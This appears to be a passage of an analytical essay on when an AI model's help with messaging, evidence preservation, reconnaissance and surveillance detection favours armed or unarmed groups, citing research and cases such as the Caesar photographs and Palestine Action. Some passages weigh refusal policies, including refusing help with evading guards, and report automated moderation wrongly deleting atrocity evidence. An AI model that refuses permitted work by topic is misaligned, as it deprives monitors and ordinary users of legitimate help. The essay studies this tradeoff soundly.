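The Taliban in Afghanistan seem to have feared informers most. They ordered companies to turn off phone towers at night so that villagers couldn't call in tips, and destroyed some towers. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, note that insurgents in India also made phone networks a central target. In Egypt in early 2011, by contrast, the government shut down the phones to keep a crowd of protesters from growing.

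We can't reliably tell whom a channel helps by looking at who tries to close it. Iraqi insurgents threatened phone companies for putting up masts too slowly. If Shapiro and Weidmann are right, the masts they demanded hurt them. Perhaps each fighter could easily see the benefits of phone coverage but not the tips that led soldiers to him.

Control matters more for broadcasting, since the owner of a station decides what all its listeners hear. Pierskalla and Hollenbach cite a finding by Warren that armed challenges to the state are rarer where mass media reach most of its territory, because governments use these media to win people over. In Rwanda, the people behind RTLM were close to those in power, so they could credibly tell listeners that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. A secret cell couldn't offer that protection even if it broadcast the same words.

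The effect of mass messaging also depends on what people are being urged to do. A mass protest and a genocide carried out by ordinary people both need many participants who are confident that others will join them. Publicity therefore helps large movements that can act openly more than small secret ones, whether or not they are violent. It usually favours unarmed campaigns because they more often need a crowd.

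### Recruits and money

Even a group that hides its plans may want to publicise its cause, because rebels depend on civilians for food, shelter and information, and most sympathisers would rather let someone else take the risk. According to Pierskalla and Hollenbach, insurgents in Iraq used phones to send propaganda to their members and to the public, and Syrian rebels used them to spread news of government atrocities and rebel victories. Peace Science Digest's *Political Violence in Post-9/11 Wars*, a summary of research on Iraq, reports that news coverage hostile to the United States emboldened insurgents by convincing undecided civilians that the insurgents' opponents were losing.

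When soldiers kill civilians, the violence can backfire by bringing supporters to the other side, as it did for the Provisional IRA as well as for unarmed campaigns. People who spread news of the killings can't easily control how others respond. Those who hear it might join a march, or they might conclude that marching is useless and look for a gun.

Public recruitment is risky for a secret group because a stranger who answers an appeal may be a police officer, and the group has to meet him to find out. The Islamic State could call openly for foreign volunteers after 2014 because it held cities where it could receive them. A cell in a country with a working police force has no such place, so it has more reason to recruit friends and relatives, which doesn't require mass messaging.

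Fundraising is somewhat easier to separate from violence. From the 1970s an American organisation, Noraid, openly collected money for the families of republican prisoners in Northern Ireland, while the British and American governments accused it of helping to arm the Provisional IRA. Its donors didn't need to know about any operation, and the volunteers who collected the money didn't have to hide. Messaging of this kind could help an armed group considerably, even if it contained nothing violent.

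### How far messaging leans

An unarmed campaign depends far more on mass messaging than a small cell preparing an attack does, because an organiser has to reach strangers and a cell can usually avoid them. The lean in requests, L, is therefore probably well below 1. We can't determine its value from the four studies, because none of them counted who sought help with messaging. The lean is weaker for armed groups that recruit or raise money in public, and it can reverse for insurgents whom the government cannot reach and for militias that the government protects.

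The effect sizes shouldn't be applied directly in the decision rule either, because each study measured the effect of gaining access to a phone network or a radio station, whereas an assistant mostly helps with the words. A union organiser who already has 5,000 subscribers may gain a clearer leaflet and save an hour. The phone studies also largely predate smartphones and social media in the places they covered, and governments can use the newer technology for surveillance and propaganda.

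Messaging requests are often easier for an assistant to judge than requests involving the other skills, because someone who wants help drafting an appeal has to reveal what it asks people to do. RTLM's broadcasts called Tutsis cockroaches and encouraged listeners to kill them. An assistant could refuse to write such a script without knowing anything about the person asking, and could still help a student announce a march. An appeal for donations that mentions only prisoners' families is much harder to judge, as is a general question about how to reach more people.

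## Evidence preservation

When organisers say that soldiers have shot unarmed marchers, the government usually denies it or says the marchers attacked first. Sympathisers may believe the organisers, but a judge, a foreign journalist or a police officer unsure whether to keep obeying orders will want proof. The evidence has to survive for years and convince people who distrust whoever recorded it.

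### From a phone to a courtroom

The usual standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley, and released in final form in 2022. It covers material that investigators find online, but most of its steps also work for a video that a witness hands over directly.

Suppose a student films from her window as soldiers fire on a march. Her phone saves the video with metadata, such as the time and often the place of recording. If she posts the video, the platform will probably compress it and may strip the metadata, so investigators want the original file as well. If they can find only the post, OHCHR's minimum standard for using it in court is to save the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the whole page.

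The investigators then calculate a hash, a short code that depends on the entire contents of the file. One common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a video of any length. Changing a single pixel would give a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. If an archive records the hash when it receives Leila's video and a lawyer calculates the same hash five years later, the lawyer knows that nobody has altered the file since the archive received it. The hash can't show that the video was genuine when it arrived. A different hash doesn't prove fraud either, because a messaging app also changes the hash when it compresses a video.

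The archive keeps one copy untouched, and analysts work on duplicates. OHCHR repeats IT experts' usual advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different location. A log called the chain of custody lists everyone who has held the file, when they had it and what they did with it. The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires this information for digital evidence, along with the identity of the source, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. A gap in the log would let a defence lawyer suggest that somebody tampered with the file during that time.

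Investigators also have to verify what the video appears to show. They can compare the buildings with satellite images, estimate the time of day from the shadows and check the weather. They look at Leila's other posts to see whether she seems to live in that city. A second video, filmed from across the street by someone she doesn't know, would be especially useful because two strangers are unlikely to have invented the same event.

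Courts can often admit a video even if nobody knows who filmed it, though judges may give it less weight. But a video might prove that soldiers killed people but not who gave the order. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, calls proof of the killings "crime-based evidence" and proof of a particular person's responsibility "linkage evidence", which bystanders can rarely film.

### How a record makes repression costly

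Repression backfires when people learn of it and consider it unjust. Martin (2026), in *When repression backfires*, illustrates this with a massacre in East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. On 12 November 1991, Indonesian troops shot at a funeral procession in Dili, the capital. Earlier massacres had attracted little attention abroad because the only witnesses were survivors who lacked the connections to publicise them. This time Western journalists were present, and the filmmaker Max Stahl got his footage out of the country, even though Australian officials searched his luggage for it.

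Indonesian authorities admitted to 19 deaths and later to 50, while an independent commission estimated 271. The footage helped win the East Timorese a great deal of foreign support, and their country became independent in 2002. Martin says only that the reaction to the massacre "arguably" played a key role in this. His caution seems right, because Indonesia allowed a referendum on independence only after protests at home had brought down its ruler, Suharto.

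Martin groups the ways governments reduce outrage into five methods, each with a counter. A preserved record helps counter some methods much more than others.

| Government's method | Campaigners' counter | What a preserved record can add |
|---|---|---|
| Covering up the act | Exposing it | Proof that it happened |
| Devaluing the victims | Showing their worth | Names and faces, but little protection against prejudice |
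| Reinterpreting events by lying, minimising or blaming others | Explaining why they were unjust | Proof against false death tolls or claims that marchers were armed |
| Using official inquiries to calm people | Continuing to mobilise | Material for a fair court, though waiting for one can weaken a campaign |
| Intimidating witnesses | Refusing to be silenced | Copies abroad that outlast threats, but also a risk of identifying witnesses |

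Even clear footage needs explaining. In 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating a motorist, Rodney King, as he lay on the ground. At the officers' first trial, their lawyers went through the video with the jury and argued that each blow followed police procedure. The jury convicted none of them, but two of the four went to prison after a second trial. *Justice Ignited* (2007), Martin's earlier book, treats the beating as a classic case of backfire because of the damage the video did to the police.

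Martin mostly works from cases like these, in which the cover-up failed. Sutton, Butcher and Svensson (2014), in *Explaining political jiu-jitsu*, tested the idea more systematically, using global data on extreme government violence against unarmed protests between 1989 and 2011 and Chenoweth and Stephan's data on campaigns. After such violence, mobilisation at home and defections by security forces were more likely if a campaign already had an organisation, but having one made no difference to the reaction abroad. Among existing campaigns, those with their own media, whether traditional or internet-based, were more likely to see both increased mobilisation at home and international repercussions.

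*Nonviolent Tactics and Violent State Repression, 1989-2010* (Sutton 2012) found only 38 cases of severe repression, of which 18 were missing from earlier studies. The protesters succeeded in ten. Sutton and colleagues also warn of a selection effect in the campaign data. A protest that soldiers crush on its first day may never grow large enough to count as a campaign.

The findings support Martin's account, but they concern media institutions, and a campaign can run a newspaper without keeping records that would satisfy a judge. Campaigns with newspapers may also be stronger in other ways. Repression sometimes succeeds despite publicity. *The failure of strategic nonviolent action in Bahrain, Egypt, Libya and Syria* (Davies, 2014) describes what happened in those four countries as "'political ju-jitsu' in reverse".

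### The Caesar photographs and the Koblenz trial

Some of the best evidence against Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria came from its own records. A military photographer, known for years only as Caesar, had to photograph the bodies of people who died in detention. He secretly copied the pictures and smuggled them out of the country in 2013. In February 2025, after Assad fell, he revealed his name, Farid al-Madhhan.

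The photographs became evidence at the trial in Koblenz, Germany, of Anwar Raslan, a former colonel who had headed investigations at Branch 251, a detention centre in Damascus. He had deserted in 2012 and found refuge in Germany. Human Rights Watch's *Seeking Justice for Syria* (2022) reports that he complained to the Berlin police that Syrian agents were following him, and signed the complaint "Colonel". The police found no evidence that he was being followed, but they took careful note of what he told them about his career.

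The trial opened in April 2020. According to dis:orient, the judges heard more than 80 witnesses over 108 days of hearings. The forensic expert Markus Rothschild had analysed 26,938 of Caesar's photographs, and TRIAL International's *Anwar Raslan* reports that his findings supported the survivors' testimony. In January 2022 the court sentenced Raslan to life in prison for crimes against humanity. CIJA's *Koblenz Court Issues Verdict in the Case of Anwar Raslan* lists his convictions as torture, 27 murders, 25 assaults and several counts of rape and sexual assault. Even with this evidence, the court convicted him of fewer than half of the 58 murders prosecutors had alleged, and ANSA (2022) reported that they couldn't prove all of the deaths.

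The photographs were mainly crime-based evidence, since they showed what had happened to detainees but not what Raslan had done. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, which monitored the trial, reports that the judges held him responsible for the branch's interrogations and prison because he ran its investigations division. His lawyers objected that the court had punished him as a representative of the regime instead of for his own guilt, according to the Justice Info report *Anwar Raslan's conviction*.

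Caesar's photographs also hurt Assad's government economically. In 2019 the US Congress named a package of sanctions after the photographer, and it repealed them only in December 2025. The verdict changed little in Damascus at the time, according to an NPR report carried by LAist, though the lawyer and torture survivor Mazen Darwish valued having a court record that refuted the regime's denials. Assad remained in power until an armed offensive overthrew him in December 2024.

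### The Syrian Archive and the deleted videos

Many other recordings of the war existed only on social media. The Syrian Archive, founded by Hadi Al Khatib, collects, verifies and labels these videos so that journalists and lawyers can search them. By 2019 it had documented 212 chemical attacks, while the French Foreign Ministry and a UN commission had confirmed 163, according to Global Voices' *'Envision a new war'* (2019). The archive may have found attacks that the official bodies missed, or it may have accepted weaker proof.

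In 2017 YouTube introduced an AI system to remove extremist content. The system shut down the accounts of 900 groups and individuals documenting the war, according to The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017). The Violations Documentation Center, which WITNESS (2017) considered a reputable monitor, lost its entire channel. In response, the Syrian Archive contacted YouTube on behalf of the affected groups and downloaded videos to its own server. The New Arab reported that the Archive had a staff of six and a budget of $96,000, part of which came from Google, YouTube's owner.

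By March 2021 the archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, but The Jordan Times reported that this was only a fraction of what had disappeared. We can't know how much important evidence was in the rest, because nobody can check what a deleted video showed unless someone else kept a copy.

YouTube was still making the same mistake in 2020, when the pandemic had made platforms rely more on automated moderation. It deleted videos by Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist documenting daily life in Idlib, and restored 17 of them after reporters asked about his account, according to the Taipei Times (2020). The article quoted a critic who said that human rights documentation and extremist material were "too often indistinguishable" to such software.

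An AI assistant that judged requests by topic could easily make the same mistake. A propagandist and a human rights monitor may have the same footage of an execution and ask similar questions about storing it. If the assistant refuses, the monitor might lose evidence, because the only copy of a video may not last until she finds help elsewhere.

### Armed groups and the police also use recordings

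A small cell preparing an attack has little reason to keep reliable records, since they would help convict its members. Larger armed groups, however, often film their operations. Syrian rebels who received American anti-tank missiles filmed themselves firing them, partly to show their sponsors that they hadn't sold the weapons. The videos made distant fighters easier to monitor, and Shapiro thinks the difficulty of such monitoring limits secret groups. Other groups publicize their attacks to attract donations or recruits. Martin observes that powerful perpetrators almost never boast of atrocities, whereas some terrorist groups openly claim them.

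Preserving evidence to prove that a recording is authentic probably helps unarmed groups much more than armed ones. An armed group's recruitment films have to impress sympathisers, who are unlikely to ask for a hash or a chain of custody. Filming and editing favour unarmed groups much less, because they help a militia publicise an ambush as easily as they help a student publicise a beating.

Armed groups can also incriminate themselves by filming. In August 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander suspected of involvement in the murder of 33 people. Al Khatib told WITNESS that it was the court's first public warrant based mostly on video and social media posts. EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools* credits the Syrian Archive with finding videos that the court used. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021 before he could stand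 trial.

In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity after seeing photographs from eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app that records the time, place and hash of each image. In Syria the activists of Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently documented Islamic State crimes until YouTube deleted their account. YouTube later restored it with the Syrian Archive's help.

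These cases show that records can expose armed groups, but it is harder to show that records restrain them. A commander who poses for the camera beside his victims is evidently not very worried about a trial. That risk may matter more to a group that wants foreign money or recognition. Martin finds that outsiders are less likely to side with resisters when both sides use violence, so armed groups also gain less sympathy than unarmed ones from records of what the government does to them.

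Footage can endanger unarmed people as well. After Iran's disputed election in 2009, a website linked to the Revolutionary Guards published photographs of protesters and asked the public to identify them. Much of this identification can now be done with face recognition. Anyone who films the authorities, such as immigration officers in the United States, may capture bystanders who would prefer to stay anonymous. OHCHR advises investigators to consider leaving out material that could endanger witnesses or victims. An archive can publish a copy with blurred faces and keep the original for a court, as long as the log records how they are related. Blurring won't protect the protesters if the police seize the original.

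The decision rule covers only what armed planners do with an answer, so it leaves out this harm, which comes from the state. An assistant should therefore subtract the harm from the benefit of helping. It can often estimate the harm from the task, since preserving a video is quite different from naming everyone in it.

### AI-generated video

In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates realistic video with sound from a written description. A campaign that shares a fabricated video of a massacre in good faith may lose its audience's trust when people learn the video is fake. Governments can also dismiss genuine videos as fakes, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. Such dismissals are an easy form of what Martin calls reinterpretation, because an official can raise doubts in a sentence but investigators may need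 weeks to answer them.

In September 2025 a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, threw out a housing lawsuit because the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video, an AI-generated imitation of a real person, as a witness's testimony. Earlier that year, the committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts had considered a special rule for suspected deepfakes but decided to hold it in reserve. The existing rules require a party to offer some evidence that a video is what the party claims it is.

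One response is to prove where a recording came from instead of trying to detect fakes afterwards. Content Credentials, a standard backed by companies including Adobe, Microsoft and Google, has the camera calculate a hash of the file and sign it with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the signature is valid and that nobody has changed the file since. Google added Content Credentials to the Pixel 10's camera in 2025. If Leila's phone signed her video as she filmed it, the archive could check whether the file had been changed before she handed it over, instead of relying on her word.

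A valid signature still doesn't prove that the soldiers were real, because a camera can film actors or a screen. Sora 2 adds a visible watermark to its videos and credentials that identify them as AI-generated, but within days of its release people were offering tools to remove the watermark. Platforms often strip credentials from genuine videos too, and many older phones never add them, so a missing credential is not evidence of forgery. If judges and journalists treated it as evidence, they would mostly reject footage from people who can't afford a new phone. Credentials may also contain details that help the police find whoever was filming.

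Corroboration therefore matters more now. Someone could generate thousands of pictures that resemble Caesar's, but would find it much harder to produce survivors whose accounts matched the pictures under cross-examination, or families who recognised the dead. Martin advises campaigners who expect violence to consider who will be a credible witness as well as how to record it. In Dili, the journalists could confirm what Stahl had filmed because they had been there too.

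## Reconnaissance and hiding it

Organisers often need to know about a place before anything happens there, whereas the journalists in Dili recorded a massacre as it happened. For example, a march steward wants to know where a crowd could get stuck, and a union organiser which gate the night shift uses.

Attackers may want the same information, but they usually also have to avoid suspicion while gathering it. Learning about a place and keeping its guards from noticing are separate skills, although people tend to discuss them together as hostile reconnaissance. The steward needs only the first because she can often ask the site manager, whereas people who can't ask also need to hide what they are doing.

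### A chance to stop an attack

Britain's National Protective Security Authority is the part of the security service MI5 that advises on physical and personnel security. Its definition of hostile reconnaissance, which the British police website ProtectUK quotes, depends on the observer's intention, which a guard can't tell from seeing someone photograph an entrance.

ProtectUK considers reconnaissance a vital part of planning a terrorist attack and says that more sophisticated attacks generally need more of it. It is also one of the few parts of the planning that strangers might witness, because a planner who visits the target has to appear there in person. Planners can do much of the rest at home, where only an informer or an intelligence service is likely to find out. The police may have only minutes to respond once an attack begins, but during reconnaissance there is still time to stop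 it.

NPSA advises sites to deny planners the information they want, detect them while they are looking for it, and deter them by making failure seem likely. Deterrence can work even if nobody identifies the planner, because it relies on his fear of failure. This also makes it hard to measure, since a planner who is put off by an alert site leaves no record and may attack somewhere else instead.

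People planning attacks are very rare, so the authorities can stop many innocent people without catching a planner (the base-rate problem). In the year to March 2010, police in Great Britain used a counter-terrorism power to stop and search about 100,000 people without needing a reason to suspect them, and arrested none of them for a terrorism offence. However, that power covered far more than reconnaissance, and the searches may have discouraged some planners.

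### How attackers prepare

The best-known American research on preparation comes from the criminologist Brent Smith and his colleagues. They had already found that terrorists are much less spontaneous than ordinary criminals and commit other crimes in preparation. *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents* (Smith, Damphousse and Roberts, 2006) examined whether public records were detailed enough to show patterns in when and where terrorists prepared. According to the trade site Police1, the team first spent two years studying 60 American cases.

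About half of the terrorists lived within 30 miles of their target and prepared within the same distance of home. About a quarter lived very far away. Many terrorists were therefore like ordinary criminals, who also tend to offend near home, though not in how long they planned. Those who lived nearby may already have known a good deal about the target, which would leave guards with less reconnaissance to notice.

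*The Terrorists' Planning Cycle* (Smith, Damphousse and Roberts, 2017) extended the work to 409 planned or completed incidents between 1975 and 2011 involving al-Qaeda and related groups, the far left, the far right and environmental groups. The environmental groups mostly destroyed property, so the sample includes both people who meant to kill and people who tried not to. It excludes 43 incidents by nationalists and separatists, the category that would include the Provisional IRA.

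Lone attackers seem to be worse at secrecy than their reputation suggests. In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues coded 198 variables for 55 lone attackers and concluded that most were neither highly lethal nor stealthy. They were generally poor at keeping their plans secure and revealed their motives and capabilities to others. In a separate set of 119 lone attackers, other people knew about the attacker's grievance, extremist views or intention to use violence before most of the attacks.

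This suggests that many lone attackers give themselves away by talking. Advice on hiding their interest in a building would not stop them from talking, so it might help them less than one would expect. It could still matter a great deal to the few who keep quiet. Reconnaissance is also only one part of the run-up to an attack. *Indicators of terrorist intent and capability* examines seven home-grown jihadist cases from 2004 to 2007 and divides the run-up into seven phases. The police may find evidence in any of them.

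All of this research depends on plots that were discovered or attacks whose perpetrators became known, so it probably misses planners who gave up early or hid well enough never to be identified. The studies also concentrate on attackers and don't measure how many peaceful people look at the same buildings, so we don't know whether reconnaissance and hiding it help armed groups more than unarmed ones.

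### Who gains from going unnoticed

How much concealment is worth depends on what happens to a plan if somebody notices. We can write the gain as

gain = (fall in the chance that somebody notices) × (chance of success if nobody notices − chance of success if somebody does)

Suppose guards notice half of careless scouts but only a tenth of careful ones. If the scout goes unnoticed, a sit-in and a bombing would each have an 80% chance of success. If a guard notices the scout, the sit-in can usually go ahead anyway, but the police will probably stop the bombing.

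| Invented numbers | Sit-in | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if nobody notices | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of success if somebody notices | 70% | 5% |
| Overall chance with a careless observer | 75% | 42.5% |
| Overall chance with a careful observer | 79% | 72.5% |
| Gain from concealment | 4 points | 30 points |

The same skill adds over seven times as much to the bombing, but violence isn't a factor in the formula. An unarmed group would gain the same 30 points if discovery ruined its plan as thoroughly.

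### Birmingham, 1963

Before the civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, Wyatt Tee Walker, who ran the staff of Martin Luther King's organisation, visited the downtown stores and counted the seats at their lunch counters, which refused to serve Black customers. He also chose walking routes from the church that would be the campaign's headquarters and worked out how long people of different ages would need to reach the stores. The organisers could then judge how many volunteers each sit-in needed and when they should leave.

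Walker later recalled using a pretext to visit the stores, but the campaign would have survived if he had been discovered. A manager who recognised him would have learned that a sit-in was likely, three years after sit-ins had spread across the South. The manager could have closed the counter, as several stores did when the protests began on 3 April. Closing lost them business, which was also the aim of the campaign's boycott.

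King then marched in defiance of a court order on 12 April, and the police arrested him. In his letter from jail, he argued that a person who breaks an unjust law must do it openly and accept the penalty. In May, the city's business leaders agreed to desegregate the lunch counters. Walker's survey had helped the campaign, but keeping it secret added very little.

### The FBI office in Media, 1971

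Eight opponents of the Vietnam War suspected that the FBI was spying on protesters and trying to suppress dissent. They called themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI, and spent months secretly observing the bureau's small office in Media, Pennsylvania, to find out whether they could get in and out without meeting anyone. On the night of 8 March 1971 they broke in, took more than 1,000 documents and later mailed copies to newspapers and politicians.

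The documents showed that the FBI had been watching students, Black organisations and the peace movement. One carried the word COINTELPRO, the bureau's name for its secret programmes to disrupt political groups. The television reporter Carl Stern sued to find out what it meant and obtained the first explanatory files in 1973. A Senate committee later documented the programmes, whose targets included King. The FBI assigned many agents to the burglary but never charged anyone, and several of the burglars revealed their names only in 2014.

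If an FBI agent had noticed the observers, the bureau could have moved the files or waited for the burglars, so the observers needed concealment as much as any bomber. Yet they hurt nobody and, like the White Rose, were a secret unarmed group. They used the reconnaissance to avoid a confrontation, so it probably made violence less likely.

We can't judge from one case how common such groups are. Historians remember this burglary because it succeeded and exposed serious government wrongdoing. A group that broke into an office and found nothing would have attracted much less sympathy.

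### How far each skill leans

Learning about a place probably has a lean close to 1 or below it. Event organisers, wheelchair users and delivery drivers all need to know how to get into a building, and much of the information is on public maps. An assistant usually adds little to what an attacker could find, and refusing would inconvenience many people.

Hiding reconnaissance from guards probably helps people whose plans would be ruined by discovery much more than it helps open campaigns, which gain little from it. Some of the people who need this secrecy are unarmed. Undercover reporters and researchers who test whether landlords discriminate sometimes need it, and people who watch police or immigration officers to warn others may too. Most people who ask how to do it may be curious or writing a thriller, but they would lose little from a refusal.

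An assistant could also consider how specific a request is. A question about why attackers fear discovery involves no named target, and answering it gives nobody a plan. A request for help avoiding the guards at a named building is much closer to action, and the person asking could be a burglar, a bomber or a peaceful activist. Even then, written advice may add little without practice, as Kenney found with militants.

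### Palestine Action and damage to property

The British group Palestine Action is hard to classify as armed or unarmed. From 2020 its activists damaged premises linked to Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, and to other businesses they believed helped it. Huda Ammori, one of the group's founders, maintains that it never promoted violence against people. But in late 2023 the group released a manual that encouraged readers to form secret cells and described reconnaissance as "vital", according to extracts in the Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026).

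On 20 June 2025 three activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base, and damaged two military aircraft. The government's ban on their group took effect on 5 July. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, serious damage to property can be terrorism if someone does it for a political cause and intends to influence the government or intimidate the public. Officials told the Home Secretary that they knew of no earlier ban based on such damage.

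How violent the group looks depends on what one counts. According to Jewish News' *Lifting Palestine Action ban would 're-arm sinister and dangerous movement'*, Ammori's barrister, Raza Husain, argued that the authorities had classed only three of the group's 385 actions over five years (less than 1%) as terrorism. Officials had also reported that 28 of the 158 actions since August 2024 (about 18%) caused significant damage.

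Both percentages leave out how bad the worst cases were. In August 2024 activists raided an Elbit factory near Bristol, causing about £1 million of damage and leaving a police officer with a fractured spine. In June 2026 a judge sentenced four of them to a total of more than 20 years in prison, according to JNS's *UK Supreme Court to reconsider Palestine Action ban* (2026).

The courts have disagreed about the ban. In February 2026 the Divisional Court found it unlawful in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). The judges accepted that the group had committed terrorism, but considered its terrorist acts too limited in scale and persistence to justify such a restriction on free speech and assembly. They left the ban in force while the government appealed. In June the Court of Appeal ruled that the ban was lawful, and that the Divisional Court should have considered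 all of the group's activities and the risk that they would escalate.

Secrecy mattered a good deal in that second ruling. The Court of Appeal relied on earlier judgments that describe civil disobedience as public, restrained and non-violent, with protesters who accept their punishment. The court considered Palestine Action's members the opposite because they planned in secret and tried to avoid detection, and it contrasted them with the suffragettes, who it said had operated openly.

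In 1913 and 1914, some suffragettes secretly planted bombs and set fire to empty buildings. Husain told the Supreme Court that suffragettes and other campaigners had used comparable or more extreme tactics, according to Yeni Şafak's *Palestine Action challenges UK terror ban at Supreme Court*. He has a point, but it doesn't settle the case, because the Court of Appeal thought the future risk to people and property was perhaps the most important consideration. The Supreme Court heard the appeal on 4 and 5 November 2026 and reserved its judgment, so the ban on Palestine Action remains in force.

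The Media burglars would not meet the Court of Appeal's description of civil disobedience either, since they hid their plans and escaped punishment. A group that hides its plans would suffer if they were discovered, but it may or may not intend to hurt anyone.

Support for a banned group is even weaker evidence. Police have arrested more than 3,300 people for peacefully opposing the ban on Palestine Action, including over 2,000 who had only held signs, according to Amnesty International figures in Common Dreams' *'Travesty of Justice'* (2026). An assistant that treated every Palestine Action sympathiser as a likely raider would make the same base-rate mistake as a guard who suspected every photographer.

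The decision rule depends less on whether we call the group armed than on how much harm a particular action is likely to do. Spraying paint on an empty office at night does much less harm than taking sledgehammers into a factory where guards are working. But activists can't be sure that a building will stay empty, and they may not react as planned when somebody arrives. Help with avoiding guards might make an encounter less likely on any one night, but it would also make the raid easier to go ahead with.

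## Detecting physical surveillance

Attackers study people as well as buildings. A journalist who notices that a stranger keeps following her, like a guard who notices someone studying an entrance, has learned of a possible attack while she can still act. But the police follow people too, and a bomber who notices them also gains time to respond. Whether detecting surveillance protects people or endangers them depends largely on who is watching and what the target does next.

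### What a warning is worth

A warning is worth nothing to someone who would carry on exactly as before. For everyone else,

net gain = (real warnings × harm avoided by responding) − (all warnings × cost of responding)

Suppose a journalist, Nadia, has 100 meetings in a year and a militia's informers follow her to ten of them. She notices the informers half the time. She also wrongly thinks somebody has followed her to one in ten of the other 90 meetings. She cancels whenever she is suspicious and loses a day's work each time. She would give up 100 days' work to keep one source safe.

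| Invented numbers | Meetings with secret sources | Meetings with the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Real warnings | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9 | 9 |
| Cost of cancelling, in days' work | 14 | 14 |
| Harm avoided, in days' work | 500 | 0 |
| Net gain | 486 | −14 |

Nadia notices followers equally well in both columns. This helps her a great deal when the militia would punish the person she is meeting, but she loses two weeks' work when everyone already knows about the meeting.

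Most of her alarms are false, even though she makes few mistakes, because usually nobody is following her. The share would be even higher for people with fewer enemies.

Nadia could also move, if she has somewhere safer to go, or record what she saw for a complaint, if the police will listen. A farmer who opposes a mine in a valley with one road may notice the mine's gunmen and still have few ways to avoid them.

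### What an armed cell does with a warning

An armed cell that notices police surveillance can abandon its attack, postpone it or go ahead. Abandoning it spares the victims, though members whom the police might have arrested stay free. Postponing it may be more dangerous in the long run, because the police can't indefinitely maintain the large team needed to watch one person around the clock. Detecting surveillance may improve the cell's chance of success by much less than the cell hopes.

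In 2007, German police were watching three members of the Islamic Jihad Union who planned to bomb American targets in Germany. The men realised they were being watched, but this didn't help them because they kept to their plan. Officers had secretly replaced their chemicals with a much weaker solution, and arrested them that September.

Other cells may respond more sensibly, but historians would find little trace of one that noticed the police and quietly gave up. Secret unarmed groups such as the White Rose and the Media burglars had the same reasons to want a warning.

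### The danger to human rights defenders

Human rights defenders are people, such as lawyers, journalists and Indigenous leaders, who work peacefully to protect the rights of others. Front Line Defenders' *Global Analysis 2025/26* records at least 357 killings of defenders in 27 countries in 2025, including 165 in Colombia. UN News' *Rights defender killings hit record high* (2026) gives a total of about 950, more than double the number a decade earlier, but that figure includes forced disappearances and covers journalists and trade unionists as well as defenders.

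Of the 357 people in the Front Line Defenders count, 64 had received direct threats. Another 31 had colleagues or neighbours who had been threatened, and 128 lived in areas where defenders regularly receive threats. The remaining 134 had no known history of threats, though some may have been threatened and kept quiet for fear of reprisals. Defenders who start paying attention to their surroundings only after a threat may therefore start too late.

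These deaths show that defenders are in danger, but not that noticing a follower would have saved them. Gunmen shot 236 of the victims, and the figures don't include how many of the killers had watched their victims first. Another 43 people died in targeted artillery or drone strikes, where this skill would be of little use.

Reports from human rights defenders are more direct evidence that people watch them. Surveillance of all kinds was among the five violations that defenders most often reported to Front Line Defenders in 2025. In the organisation's casework and grants, it made up 10% to 12% of reports from women, from men, and from transgender and gender non-conforming people. Physical surveillance was also among the five most common problems in two of the five world regions that the organisation's digital protection programme covers. Front Line Defenders warns that these reports aren't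 representative because they come only from defenders who know the organisation and choose to contact it.

Defenders are also a small part of the unarmed people who might want this skill. The US Justice Department estimated that about 3.4 million people in the United States experienced stalking in 2019. Even if a small fraction of them asked an assistant whether someone was following them, they would probably far outnumber the armed planners who asked.

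### Does training help?

Several organisations teach surveillance detection openly, although some governments have prosecuted people for taking part in security training. Protection International's *Surveillance and counter-surveillance for human rights defenders and their organisations* (2014) adapts a Guatemalan booklet from 2011 for use in Kenya. It explains that attackers gather information, then weigh the likely benefit of an attack against the consequences for themselves, before deciding whether to go ahead. A defender who notices them early may be able to withhold information or make those consequences worse by exposing them. It also warns that defenders may unknowingly lead followers to witnesses and victims, so the skill can protect those people too.

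Aid workers face similar risks, and Humanitarian Outcomes' *Hostile surveillance* draws on the experience of human rights workers to advise them. It notes that some watchers make themselves visible to intimidate. Targets need little skill to notice these watchers, but may need a lot of help deciding what to do.

Front Line Defenders' *Module 18*, a lesson plan for a 75-minute workshop, warns that a sophisticated surveillance operation may be impossible to detect and that clumsy countermeasures can put defenders at greater risk. It describes itself as a basic introduction because people need much more training to deal with professionals.

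Neither organisation's guide cites evidence that this training prevents attacks. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of trained and untrained defenders in similar danger. Such a comparison would be difficult because the people who seek training often have the most determined enemies, so they might suffer more attacks than other defenders even if the training worked. Chenoweth and Stephan found that training was associated with stronger campaigns, but they studied foreign training for activists in general, so their finding doesn't help much here. For now, the main argument for teaching defenders this skill is that organisations with long experience of attacks consider it worthwhile.

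Written advice may still help unarmed people more than armed cells, because many unarmed people face less capable watchers. Protection International mentions neighbours and street vendors who keep watch because they have been paid or intimidated. A violent ex-husband is also unlikely to have a trained team. An armed cell in a country with competent police has to notice professionals, which takes the kind of practical skill that the militants Kenney studied struggled to learn from the internet.

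Not every defender has this advantage. Front Line Defenders attributes 65 of the killings in 2025 to alleged state actors and 131 to alleged non-state actors, and the perpetrators of most of the others are unknown. A defender being followed by a state security service has the same problem as the cell, and some criminal gangs and militias are also good at surveillance.

### When communities warn each other

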